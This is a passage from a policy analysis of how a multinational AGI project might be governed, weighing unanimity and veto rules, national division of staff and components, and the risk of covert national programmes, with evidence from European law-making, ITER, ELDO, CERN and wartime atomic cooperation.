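| 0.9 | 39% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 73% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25% | 18% |

The last column is the closest to Forethought's design, in which the United States has 52 per cent of the votes. The other members could never have more than 48 per cent between them, so they couldn't reach a simple majority or two thirds without the United States. The voting rules therefore give a national veto only to the United States, the member that the others most want to restrain.

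If nine founders each approved 90% of proposals, they would agree unanimously less than half the time. If they voted again every month with the same odds, an average proposal would take between two and three months to pass. If each founder approved only 70% of proposals, it would take about two years, compared with six weeks if approval from any six founders were enough.

The bottom row could describe a reckless release that each government has an even chance of wrongly approving. A rule requiring approval from any six founders would let the release through a quarter of the time, compared with one time in 512 under unanimity.

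Real votes wouldn't be independent, though. The founders would read the same test results, and five of them already share intelligence, so they would tend to approve or refuse together. If they always voted the same way, unanimity would succeed 90 per cent of the time in the first row and the threshold would make no difference. Voting together also weakens the protection, because nine governments that rely on one faulty test can all make the same mistake. In the bottom row, they would then approve the reckless release half the time.

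Governments also bargain, so a refusal is often the start of a negotiation. In April 1975 the European Commission, which drafts European laws, proposed lower tariffs on a list of farm and fish products. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) traces the negotiations through the archives. Ireland objected to several of the cuts on fish, and Italy to the one on bitter oranges. The governments passed the regulation two months later, under a treaty article that almost always required unanimity. By then they had dropped the oranges and canned salmon from the list and set higher tariffs on mackerel and herring than the Commission had proposed.

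A veto may therefore change a decision more than it delays it. An AGI project might win a country's vote by agreeing to build a data centre in an unsuitable place, which would make the project less efficient even if every vote took place on time.

How strict a two-thirds rule would be also depends on which shares count. If only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and could carry a major decision alone unless six founders also had to agree. If all shares counted and nobody outside the founding group supported the proposal, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, which is barely enough, so almost any one of them could block it. Nobody can say how slow the votes would be until the treaty's drafters settle this.

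### Nine governments in Europe

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had nine members from 1973 to 1980. Its treaty required unanimity for some laws and a "qualified majority" for others. A qualified majority was about 71 per cent of the weighted votes, close to the two thirds in Forethought's design.

*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) examined 1,141 proposals for European Community directives, an important type of European law, from 1974 to 1995. Between 1974 and 1979, proposals under majority voting took on average 74 per cent less time than proposals under unanimity. If a directive that needed unanimity took two years, a similar one that needed only a majority would have taken about six months. The paper was testing the view, held by most scholars, that every government had a veto in practice and the Community was nearly paralysed. That view rested on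 France's insistence in 1966 that governments keep talking until all agreed whenever very important interests were at stake.

Majority voting could work even when governments rarely voted, because a minister who knows that the others can outvote him has a reason to settle. Golub and Ovádek looked at which rule applied to each proposal instead of counting votes. They studied 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, covering lesser kinds of law as well as directives, and measured the rate at which governments adopted proposals still under discussion. Majority voting raised this rate by nearly 30 per cent at three weeks, 70 per cent at three months and 125 per cent at a year, so it helped most with the proposals that took longest. In December 1974 the governments announced that they would stop insisting on unanimity for everything. The announcement made no measurable difference, apparently because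 the majority rule was already working.

Some of the gap is probably due to the subjects of the laws. The governments that wrote the treaty chose which matters would require unanimity, and presumably picked those on which they expected to disagree. Golub did not adjust for the importance of each directive, arguing that any ranking would be subjective.

Governments could sometimes change the voting rule as well. In the farm tariff cases that Golub and Ovádek examined, the Commission made 21 proposals under an article that allowed majority voting, and ministers moved 19 of them to the article that usually required unanimity. Members of an AGI project might do the same by arguing that a routine decision was a major one.

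Disagreement between governments seems to affect speed at least as much as the voting rule does. The median time to adopt a directive fell from 1,177 days for those proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978, with no change in the treaty. After 1979 majority voting cut the time by only 13 per cent. Golub blames Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and threatened to obstruct European business until Britain got some of its money back. But the calculation compares proposals made from 1979 onwards with earlier ones, so it can't separate Thatcher's effect from that of other changes at the time, such as the economic slump after the oil shock of 1979.

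A 1987 treaty reform extended majority voting in Europe, and hundreds of single-market laws followed. Tsebelis cites this as a success, but Golub finds that individual directives didn't pass any faster. The reform also gave the European Parliament a second reading of many laws, which increased the time they took by 147 per cent. A later procedure that let Parliament reject a law outright increased the time by 174 per cent. An AGI project could make the same mistake if it relaxed its vetoes and then added delays through an expert board and a court.

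Other studies agree on the direction of these effects but not on their size. König (2007), using all the Commission's proposals from 1984 to 1999, also finds that majority voting made decisions easier, but that Parliament's involvement lengthened decision-making only modestly. Golub's *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007) finds that, over the Union's whole history, majority voting sped up the most important kinds of law and extreme differences between governments slowed them. Admitting new members did not slow them, which fits Tsebelis's point that the number of governments matters less than how far apart their positions are. Majority voting may no longer have this advantage. Among 1,124 directives that the Union adopted between 1990 and 2019, the voting rule had no detectable effect on speed after 2004.

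These figures suggest that a unanimity rule could multiply the time a contested decision takes, but would slow decisions much less when the members broadly agreed. They can't predict how many days a vote on an AI model would take, because European ministers were writing laws for a continent, with no rival about to overtake them.

### Governments that interfere

Governments can damage a shared organisation without formally vetoing anything. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall 2017) compares 53 international organisations, using performance ratings by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments. It also scores each organisation's independence from member states from 0 to 6, based on whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, whether the governing body decides by majority, and how much money comes from non-state donors or the organisation's own earnings.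 Lall calculated this score twice, once from the formal rules and once from how the organisation worked in practice, as reported mainly in a survey of the organisations' heads.

Each extra point of independence in practice went with an average rating about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjusting for the organisation's age, staff numbers and field offices. Independence on paper made no significant difference. The two independence scores were only loosely correlated (0.35).

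Two food agencies in Rome make decisions differently from how their rules suggest. The Food and Agriculture Organization can pass most decisions by majority, but its members almost always wait for consensus, and committees of government delegates write its main policies. The World Food Programme's rules favour unanimity, but its staff write the plans and its board often votes on politically sensitive matters. During the Cold War, its officials got aid projects in Cuba and Vietnam approved despite American opposition. The two agencies have similar mandates and about 4,000 staff each, but the World Food Programme had the eighth-highest rating among fifty organisations and the Food and Agriculture Organization had the fifth-lowest. Part of the difference may be that it is easier to earn a good rating by delivering food than by giving advice.

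Lall's results provide little evidence about vetoes alone, because the voting rule is only one of six parts of the score. Governments may also leave an organisation alone because it performs well. Lall tried to rule this out by using the technical complexity of an organisation's work to predict its independence, and got similar results. But that method works only if complexity affects performance solely through independence, which nobody can verify.

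A deeper problem with the comparison is that an independent food agency can't overthrow its members, whereas the checks on an AGI project should prevent it from becoming something no government could restrain. The project's members might still copy the World Food Programme in part, by letting staff plan the research while governments keep control over what the project does with the results.

### Locks on the last step

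Nuclear weapons suggest that controls on use can leave other work largely undisturbed. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Troops could guard, move and maintain a locked weapon, but they couldn't arm it without a code from higher up. Physicists and factories could still design and build better bombs without the code.

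Dual-key control gives each of two governments a veto in much the same way. Britain had sixty American Thor missiles between 1959 and 1963. British crews operated them, but an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither country could use them alone. The second key added little delay, since a Thor already took about 15 minutes to prepare for launch. The key was also harder to ignore than the promise of mutual consent the two governments had exchanged in 1943.

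Even a lock that causes little delay can annoy the people who have to use it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they wouldn't slow down a launch. The Air Force denied it.

AI is harder to lock than a bomb, which can sit in a bunker for decades, because an AGI project would run its best models every day, partly to do research. The major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty include deploying a model but not starting a training run, so the United States could presumably approve a training run on its own.

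The effect of the other founders' votes then depends largely on what "deploy" means. If it means offering a model to customers, the votes would hardly affect research, but a plotter inside the project could use a model without releasing it. If it includes running a model inside the project, the votes would cover that danger but also affect daily work.

How much national vetoes would slow the project depends heavily on the number of votes. Suppose the project finishes a major model every six months and each vote takes two weeks. One vote per model would add at most 8 per cent to the schedule, even if all other work stopped during the vote. Four votes, one for each kind of checkpoint in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would add at most 31 per cent. A vote on every experiment would nearly halt research.

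The members could avoid many of these votes by agreeing on conditions in advance. The draft treaty already provides for a "responsible scaling policy", which would need the support of two thirds of the votes. If this policy set out which tests a model had to pass and who could then use it for what, researchers who met the conditions could carry on without asking nine governments. The founders would still have to check that the researchers had met them, but inspectors can often do that while the work continues.

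### Delay on purpose

The members might want some of the delay. One of Forethought's reasons for an international project is to gain room to slow down while AI is rapidly improving itself, because it thinks even short pauses then could do a great deal of good. Forethought would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for more control over stopping and starting.

That argument strongly supports a vote on whether AI systems should design their successors without supervision, but it does little to justify a vote that drags on because one founder wants a data centre. Members can use a veto to cause delay at any time, whether or not the moment is dangerous. A pause also does little good unless someone uses it to find out whether the system is safe.

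A temporary right to pause would work better than a permanent veto. For example, the treaty could let any three founders halt a training run for sixty days, after which six would have to agree to extend the halt. The founders would then know in advance the longest delay a small group could cause, provided that the group couldn't start another pause. Similarly, Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't block them permanently.

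Deadlines can also limit the time that governments spend arguing. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) imagines a consortium of AI developers in which penalties take effect within 72 hours of a verified breach, without political negotiation. This might just move the argument to an earlier stage, since a government that wanted to protect an offender could dispute the verification. Young also assumes that an audit catches an offender only 80 per cent of the time.

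Consent by silence addresses another cause of delay, slow replies from governments. Under this procedure, which NATO uses, a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. Suppose none of the nine founders objects to a proposal, but each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to reply by the deadline. If the project requires written approval from all nine, the proposal has only a 63 per cent chance of passing on time. If silence counts as consent, it is certain to pass on time, and any founder could still have blocked it by objecting.

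If silence counts as consent, a government may approve a proposal it hasn't understood. A plotter could send the members hundreds of technical requests a week and hide the important one among them, and the smaller founders might not have enough experts to spot it. Consent by silence therefore suits decisions members can reverse, such as a new test or a modest increase in computing power. The project can't recall published weights, so releasing them should require explicit consent.

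## Would dividing staff and work among nations weaken the project?

Dividing staff or work affects a joint project every day, whereas a vote interrupts it only occasionally. Split staffing could mean three different things, which are unlikely to be equally damaging.

- **Mixed teams:** people from several countries share an office, a codebase and a manager.
- **Reserved posts:** each member gets a fixed number of jobs, or a particular job such as head of security.
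- **Assigned components:** each country builds a whole part of the system. Japan might prepare the training data, for example, while Germany writes the software that runs the chips and Britain runs the safety tests.

Reserved posts resemble loyalty vetting, because both exclude able candidates on grounds other than ability. As with a ruler's trusted officers, the loss is small if the rule covers a few posts but grows quickly if it covers a whole laboratory. Assigned components resemble a divided force, whose units train apart, answer to different commanders and first work together in battle. Mixed teams have no close counterpart in coup-proofing, because a ruler who fears a coup usually keeps officers from different units apart, whereas potential rivals on a mixed team work together and can watch one another.

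### A rocket in national stages

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was an unusually pure case of assigning components to different nations. Six European countries and Australia agreed in 1962 to set it up to build a satellite launcher, Europa. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance equipment and the Netherlands the radio links, and Australia provided the launch site.

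ELDO had a central secretariat, but governments placed most contracts with their own firms, and no single company was responsible for the whole rocket. If the secretariat's engineers saw that two stages wouldn't work together, they could ask for a change but had little power to order one.

Europa's estimated cost started at about £70 million and had roughly doubled by 1966. The British stage flew well from 1964, but the French stage failed in both of its tests in 1967 and the German stage failed in 1968 and 1969. In June 1970 the nose cone didn't come off, and the rocket was too heavy to reach orbit. In November 1971 the guidance computer of a newer version failed, and the rocket broke up within three minutes. The members cancelled Europa in 1973, after eleven launches had put no satellites in orbit.

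The failed launches alone are weak evidence against dividing the work, because early rockets often failed. Only four of the eleven flights were attempts to reach orbit. The American Vanguard rocket, a purely national project, reached orbit in three of its eleven attempts between 1957 and 1959. A rocket with that success rate would fail four times in a row with probability (8/11)⁴, or about 28 per cent.

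Ariane, which many of the same countries built next, is better evidence. This time France paid for most of the project and the French space agency managed all of it, though firms in other countries made many of the parts. Ariane reached orbit on its first launch, in December 1979, and the first version succeeded in nine of its eleven flights. The new management doesn't explain all of this success, because European engineers had learned from Europa's failures and France had already built a small launcher of its own. But it seems a project can succeed with parts made in several countries if one organisation can tell all the manufacturers what to do.

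ELDO also depended on every supplier staying. In 1968 Britain announced that it would not pay for further development, even though the rocket's first stage was British. A country that builds an essential component has something close to a veto, whatever the treaty's voting rules are.

### A reactor in national parts

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. In November 2006, its seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the agreement to build it. They contribute mostly parts instead of money. All of them wanted to learn how to make the difficult parts, so they divided even single components among themselves. Europe and South Korea each make sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas, and six members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets.

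ITER's central organisation designs the machine, but the members' own agencies control most of the money and sign the contracts. When the designers altered a part, the agency making it had to pay for the change, so it had a reason to resist. In 2013, an outside review of ITER's management urged the members to align the interests of the central organisation and the agencies. The members later gave the director-general a reserve fund to pay for design changes.

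In 2006 ITER's members expected to start the reactor in 2016, at a cost of about €5 billion. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and asked for about €5 billion more, on top of a budget that had already grown several times over. The pandemic and faulty parts both contributed to the latest delay. The edges of some vessel sections didn't match the specifications, which made them hard to weld together, and cooling pipes had cracked. Workers had to lift out a section they had already installed.

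National projects can also run far behind schedule and over budget. The National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, opened in 2009, about seven years late, and cost roughly three times the original estimate. ITER is larger and its design is at least as new, so some of its delay would probably have happened under any management.

The Joint European Torus (JET), an earlier fusion machine near Oxford, is a more useful comparison because it was also international. A single team with its own budget built it between 1978 and 1983, close to the planned time and cost. JET was much simpler than ITER and its members were on friendlier terms, but its engineers could also change a design without persuading a foreign agency to pay for the change.

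### Does each partner add to the bill?

People who work on European arms projects have a rule of thumb for the cost of dividing work, which the economist Keith Hartley has discussed in his research on joint weapons programmes. If one country could develop an aircraft for *C*, then *n* countries together will spend

total cost = √*n* × *C*

If a programme would cost one country *C*, each of *n* equal partners pays *C*/√*n*. Four partners together spend twice as much as one country would, but each pays half of what it would have paid alone. Under a companion rule, development time grows with the cube root of *n*, so a programme that would take one country ten years would take four partners about sixteen.

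| Partners | Total cost compared with a national programme | Each partner's share | Part of the spending lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 71% | 29% |
| 4 | 2 times | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 3 times | 33% | 67% |

The Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain developed together, shows where such losses come from. The governments divided the work roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy. Italy built the left wing, Spain built the right wing, and each of the four countries had its own final assembly line.

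The evidence for the rule itself is thin. A proper test would compare the cost of building the same aircraft jointly and nationally, but no government pays for both. The nearest match to the Eurofighter is the Rafale, which France built after leaving the joint project in 1985. But the two aircraft differ, France needed a version for its aircraft carrier, and governments define development costs differently. Governments may also be more likely to share the most difficult projects, which would have been expensive anyway.

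Even if the rule fits projects with two, three or four partners, it may not fit larger ones. For two, three and four partners, it gives costs of 1.4, 1.7 and 2 times the national cost. A different rule, in which each extra partner adds a third of the national cost, gives 1.3, 1.7 and 2. These figures are too close for anyone to tell which rule is right from the records of a few aircraft. But for nine partners, the first rule gives three times the national cost and the second about 3.7 times.

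A joint AGI project would be a bad bargain for the United States if the square-root rule held for nine founders. If the founders contributed money in proportion to their equity in Forethought's design, they would together contribute about 1.3 times as much as the United States alone (67 per cent against 52). But the rule would triple the cost of everything, so the United States would get less than half of what it could build with its own money.

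But eight small partners shouldn't cause as much waste as eight equal ones. One way to allow for this is to replace *n* with the "effective number" that political scientists use to count rival armies. If the eight smaller founders have equal shares, the effective number of founders is about 1.6 and its square root is about 1.3, so the United States would roughly break even. Nobody has tested this version, and both calculations assume that the founders divide the work as arms makers do.

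### Jobs by passport

There is less evidence on reserved posts. In ITER's early years, each member had a place among the top managers, and the 2013 review recommended having fewer top managers. Quotas for top posts create jobs the project doesn't need and can exclude better candidates. Managers who owe their positions to a government may also feel obliged to defend that government's share of the work.

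At JET, the problem was unequal pay. Most of its British staff worked for the British atomic energy authority and earned much less than colleagues from other countries who did the same work. They went to court, and in 1996 European judges ruled in their favour. JET kept working despite this, but a joint AGI project would be competing for researchers whom private companies pay extremely well. If an American on the project earned several times as much as a Dutch colleague for the same work, the Dutch researcher would probably leave for a company.

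How much quotas would weaken the project depends on how evenly talent is spread among its members. Nine rich countries have plenty of good software engineers and accountants. But people who have led the training of a very large model are rare, and most of them work for a few companies. Reserving such a post for a small member might leave two or three candidates, or none.

### One organisation, many nationalities

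CERN had twelve founding members in 1954, so under the square-root rule it should have cost about three and a half times as much as a national laboratory. But its members contribute money, according to national income, and CERN hires its own staff to design and run the accelerators. In November 1959 it started up what was then the world's most powerful accelerator, some months before Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States finished a very similar one. The two laboratories were not purely competing, since the Americans had shared the idea that made both machines possible in 1952. Still, this is a rare case of an international laboratory and a national one attempting the same task at the same time.

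CERN's members care about getting their money back in contracts. A firm from a country that has had few contracts can sometimes win one by matching the lowest bid. This gives the country a chance at the work without guaranteeing it any particular part.

The detectors on CERN's largest accelerator are an exception to this pattern. Research institutes in dozens of countries paid for and built parts of them, much as ITER's members do, and the detectors worked. The physicists mostly gave each job to institutes that were already good at it, and CERN coordinated the assembly. Separate teams built the two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to different designs. Both teams reported the Higgs boson in July 2012, so each confirmed the other's result. An AGI project that paid two developers to check each other would get the same kind of assurance, but against betrayal as well as error.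 CERN has never had to worry about betrayal, because its discoveries could not help anyone overthrow a government.

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's design, kept most of the engineering under one manager. The American company Comsat held 61 per cent of the shares when governments signed the interim agreements in August 1964, and it ran the system for all of them. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit by April 1965, and its network covered the globe in 1969, when Europa had not yet launched a satellite. Intelsat had an easier task, however, because American firms already knew how to build the satellites and American rockets launched them. Its partners also disliked Comsat's role. European governments wanted more of the contracts for their own firms, and under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, Intelsat phased out Comsat's management.

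A single managing company would be an awkward choice for a project whose members fear an American takeover. It is efficient because it leaves the work to the United States, which already has the best firms, but the United States is also the country most able to seize the result.

Mixed teams might keep much of this efficiency without requiring as much trust. The closest military precedent is the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships with nuclear missiles that the United States proposed to its NATO allies in the early 1960s. No country would have supplied more than 40 per cent of a ship's crew, so none could have sailed away with the missiles, and split staffing has almost exactly the same purpose.

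The US Navy tested such a crew on the destroyer USS *Claude V. Ricketts* in 1964 and 1965. About half the sailors were American, and the rest came from Britain, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and West Germany. The Navy judged the trial a success, though the allies never agreed on the fleet. The trial suggests that such crews can handle daily work, but the ship had an American captain and saw no combat, and the American government was promoting the idea it was testing. The trial also didn't test whether the foreign sailors would stop a captain who tried to seize the ship's weapons.

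Research on civilian teams has found something similar. *Unraveling the Effects of Cultural Diversity in Teams* (Stahl et al., 2010) combined 108 studies covering more than 10,000 teams. Culturally diverse teams had more conflict over their tasks and were less close-knit, but they were also more creative, and on average they performed about as well as other teams. American AI companies already employ researchers from dozens of countries, apparently without much trouble, though they don't ask those researchers to watch one another on behalf of their governments.

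Mixed teams may also leak more. About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked in many of the groups at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory. They made important contributions, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The British had cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. A joint AGI project would have to decide whether to trust nine governments' clearances in the same way.

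### Many contingents under one commander

Peacekeeping is a harder test, because peacekeepers carry weapons and sometimes have to use them. Bove and Ruggeri (2016), in *Kinds of Blue*, found that United Nations missions with a more diverse mix of nationalities were associated with fewer civilian deaths. One of their measures of diversity is the chance that two peacekeepers picked at random come from different countries. This is 0.5 for a mission drawn equally from two countries and 0.9 for one drawn equally from ten.

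This score is one minus the sum of squared shares used in Pilster and Böhmelt's formula, yet among the armies they studied, higher scores went with worse results. Command may explain the difference. United Nations contingents have a shared force commander, which a ruler's rival forces often lack, and the contingents don't exist to fight one another. But protecting civilians is very different from winning a battle, so the two results may not have a common explanation.

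The finding also doesn't show that mixed teams work well, because peacekeepers usually serve in national battalions with their own officers, and governments often restrict what their troops may do. A mission is therefore more like a project whose components are assigned to different countries than like the mixed crew of the *Ricketts*. Missions that already look likely to succeed may also attract troops from more countries. Bove and Ruggeri's result is good evidence against the idea that nationality always divides a force fatally, but it doesn't show how a laboratory should organize its staff.

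### A European laboratory with seven founders

Europe is about to provide a new example. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities can provide.

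EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the German technology company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of computing time on AI chips a year for five years, using public machines. This is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Each country's exact contribution is still undecided, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

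The founders intend EFAI to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for joint projects between member states. Such a consortium has its own legal personality, an assembly of members that makes the main decisions, and a director whom the assembly appoints. The Commission can veto decisions about any work that a central EU programme pays for. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS research institute.

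It isn't yet clear how EFAI will choose its staff, or whether the founders will expect jobs and projects in return for their contributions. The announcement emphasises a single laboratory and keeping talented researchers in Europe, which sounds more like CERN than ELDO. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), similarly proposes bringing leading researchers together and giving them resources and autonomy. In a submission on European research policy, CFG also calls for lean governance that empowers project leaders, alongside a wider network of researchers across Europe.

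Computing power may be the hardest thing to keep together. If EFAI's chips were split evenly among sites in seven countries, each site would have about 1,600. Training one large model works best on chips with very fast connections between them. Researchers can train a model across distant sites, but this involves compromises that a single data centre avoids. Each government might also want the use of its own machine to be visible at home, in which case the largest experiments would suffer first.

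EFAI is a research laboratory, not an AGI project with safeguards against a seizure of power, and its commitment to open science is almost the opposite of locking up model weights. It is also small for a frontier project. The private pledge is €160 million a year, while CFG, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, says that frontier training will need billion-dollar budgets from 2027. EFAI could eventually show whether seven governments can share an AI laboratory without dividing it up, but not how well such a laboratory works when its members fear that one of them will steal the result.

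### Why components are the worst thing to divide

Of the ways to divide staff and work, assigning each nation its own components probably weakens a joint project most. This arrangement worked badly in ELDO and ITER, where nobody at the centre had enough authority over the people making the parts, and better in Ariane and CERN's detectors, where somebody coordinated the whole. Nobody has measured the difference well, but the likely cause is weak coordination, much as in armies whose units never train together.

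AI would be difficult to build with the work divided among nations. Rocket stages meet at a few joints that engineers can specify in advance, but the parts of an AI system affect one another in ways nobody can fully predict. A change in the training data can alter how the model responds to later training, which changes what the safety tests need to look for. If nine countries each built one component, 36 pairs of components might interact badly. Researchers find such problems by trying things and talking to whoever did the previous step, which is harder when that person works for another government's contractor.

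Dividing the components would also protect the members less than it seems to. Nobody could launch the Europa rocket without its British stage, however many French and German stages they had. But a finished model's weights contain the product of everyone's work, and a country that copies them can run the model without its partners. Division would therefore weaken the project throughout development, and much of the protection it offered would be lost once the model was finished, when the members needed it most.

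Reserving posts for each nation would usually weaken the project less than dividing the work among nations. But a strict quota for the most senior researchers might do more harm than giving one country a self-contained task, such as testing finished models.

Mixed teams under one manager seem to weaken the project least, provided that it hires mainly on ability. But hiring only on ability might produce almost entirely American teams, with few foreign witnesses where they were needed. The members could therefore reserve a few posts for people whose main job is to watch, such as auditors, security staff and the holders of the keys to the weights. Those jobs need competent people but not the world's best AI researchers, and a candidate's loyalty to another government would be a reason to hire them.

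## Would members start covert national programmes?

Many members of a joint AGI project would have reasons to hedge, but few could hide a programme large enough to matter. Training an advanced model takes many chips, and most of the nine founders in Forethought's design have few. The United States has by far the most, so it is the member best able to run a covert national programme, and it is also the member the others most want to restrain.

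### How rulers make up for a weak army

The closest military evidence comes from Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), who argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders who have weakened their own forces by coup-proofing look for other protection when they face a foreign threat. They may pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or form alliances. Saddam Hussein, for example, feared that a larger conventional army would threaten him at home, and used chemical weapons to help his struggling troops against Iran.

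Brown and colleagues tested the argument on countries around the world between 1970 and 2001 and found support for it. They measured coup-proofing both by Pilster and Böhmelt's effective number of ground forces and by whether an ethnic minority ruled the country, as a sign that the rulers favoured their own group in the officer corps.

Some of the effects are implausibly large. In one comparison, the model gives a country under minority rule a 98 per cent chance of having nuclear weapons, compared with 43 per cent for a country without it. Only about ten countries have ever built them, so even the lower figure is far too high for an ordinary state. At least some of the comparisons use Iraq's circumstances in 1986, during its long war with Iran. The gap may also depend heavily on South Africa, which built nuclear weapons under apartheid. South Africa would be an awkward example because its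 army was stronger than its neighbours'. Brown and colleagues reply that the army could have been even stronger had it recruited from the whole population.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. Hillel Frisch argued that a ruler with a powerful ally can risk dividing his army, so some alliances may have come before the coup-proofing. Data on secret weapons are also never complete. Brown and colleagues consulted several experts on chemical weapons, and none could say for certain whether Peru had ever had a programme.

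Even if the finding is right, it is weak evidence about a joint AGI project. These rulers were making up for a weakness in their own armies. Some did so openly, and until the 1990s no general treaty banned owning chemical weapons. A member with a covert AI programme would break a promise to its partners and risk losing the benefits of the partnership. The finding about alliances might even point the other way, because if a state can make up for weakness with either weapons or allies, a member that trusts its allies in the project has less need of a secret programme.

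### What a member would weigh up

Suppose a member gains *G* if its hidden programme stays hidden and loses *L* if its partners discover it. The programme costs *K* either way, and the chance of detection is *p*. If honest membership counts as zero, cheating pays when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *K* > 0

or, rearranged, when *p* is less than (*G* − *K*)/(*G* + *L*). With invented values of 10 for the gain, 20 for the loss and 1 for the cost, a detection chance of 30 per cent is enough to deter the member. The table shows how that threshold changes when the project goes badly. The cost stays at 1 throughout.

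| Situation | Gain if hidden | Loss if caught | Detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project, trusted partners | 10 | 20 | 30% |
| Slow project | 14 | 16 | 43% |
| Distrust of partners | 20 | 20 | 48% |
| Fear of exclusion | 10 | 10 | 45% |
| All three problems | 24 | 8 | 72% |

When the joint project is slow, a member gains more from running its own programme and loses less if it is expelled.

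Distrust makes a hidden programme valuable as insurance. In the table, the member thinks there is a one in four chance that a partner will betray it. If that happened and the member had no programme of its own, it would lose 40, so a programme that prevented this loss would be worth an extra 10.

A member that fears exclusion has less to lose by cheating. If it thinks its partners are 50% likely to shut it out whatever it does, the threat of expulsion deters it half as much.

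*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds a fuller model of the same choice for two countries that agree to hold back AI. The only punishment for cheating is that the race resumes. In the paper's main example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough to deter one, though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Inspectors in this example take 31 months on average to find a programme. By the model's formula, they would have to cut that average to about five months to reduce the cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent.

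In the same model, a country might refuse to join an agreement whose inspections would have worked, because monitoring is expensive and exposes secrets. Even with enough monitoring to deter one country from cheating alone, both might start covert programmes if each expects the other to.

Both calculations assume the punishment would be carried out, but the members of a joint project might not go through with it. They would find it hard to expel the United States with half the project's computing power on American soil. They might also hesitate to expel the Netherlands if they needed Dutch machines to make chips. A small member with no essential industry would have the most to fear from punishment, but would also be the least able to build anything dangerous.

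### Britain's lost partnership

Britain and the United States tried a partnership of this kind during the Second World War. Roosevelt and Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) on 19 August. The two governments promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against others or give others information about it without each other's consent. They set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to supervise the work.

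The consent rule didn't delay the bomb. Britain consented in July 1945 to its use against Japan, about two weeks before the first test. But the agreement was much weaker on what Britain would get afterwards. It provided for full exchange of scientific research between people working on the same problems, but information about large plants would be shared only under arrangements the committee approved. Churchill also let the American president set the terms on which Britain could share in any commercial benefits.

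Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the State Department's side of what followed. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain then asked for help with plants to make plutonium, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, complained that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act sharply restricted what American officials could share. When Congress passed the Act, most of its members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement.

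In January 1947 Attlee and a few ministers secretly decided to build a British atomic bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952, under the direction of William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos.

The order of events makes this less clear evidence than it seems that exclusion leads partners to start national programmes. According to Arneson, the British had decided to produce atomic material at home soon after Japan's surrender, and had announced large plutonium reactors before Congress passed the Act. Britain probably wanted a bomb anyway, because it was a great power and had doubts about American protection. The cutoff strengthened the case for a bomb but made it harder to build one.

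Britain didn't breach the agreement either, because the agreement didn't forbid a British programme. Attlee hid the decision from Parliament and most of his cabinet, but American officials knew about the reactors. The case is therefore better evidence that a partner will hedge than that it will cheat.

Britain also had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and British stocks piled up while the Americans ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, partly to get that ore. Under the resulting arrangement of January 1948, which replaced the Quebec Agreement, Britain received information in nine areas and gave up its veto over American use of the bomb. Members of a joint AGI project might also trade their vetoes for some access to the technology if those vetoes protected them from misuse but didn't guarantee them the use of what they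 had helped to build.

### A secret programme under a ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a much clearer case of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing or possessing such weapons, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign. Over the next few years it greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation officially developing medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme.

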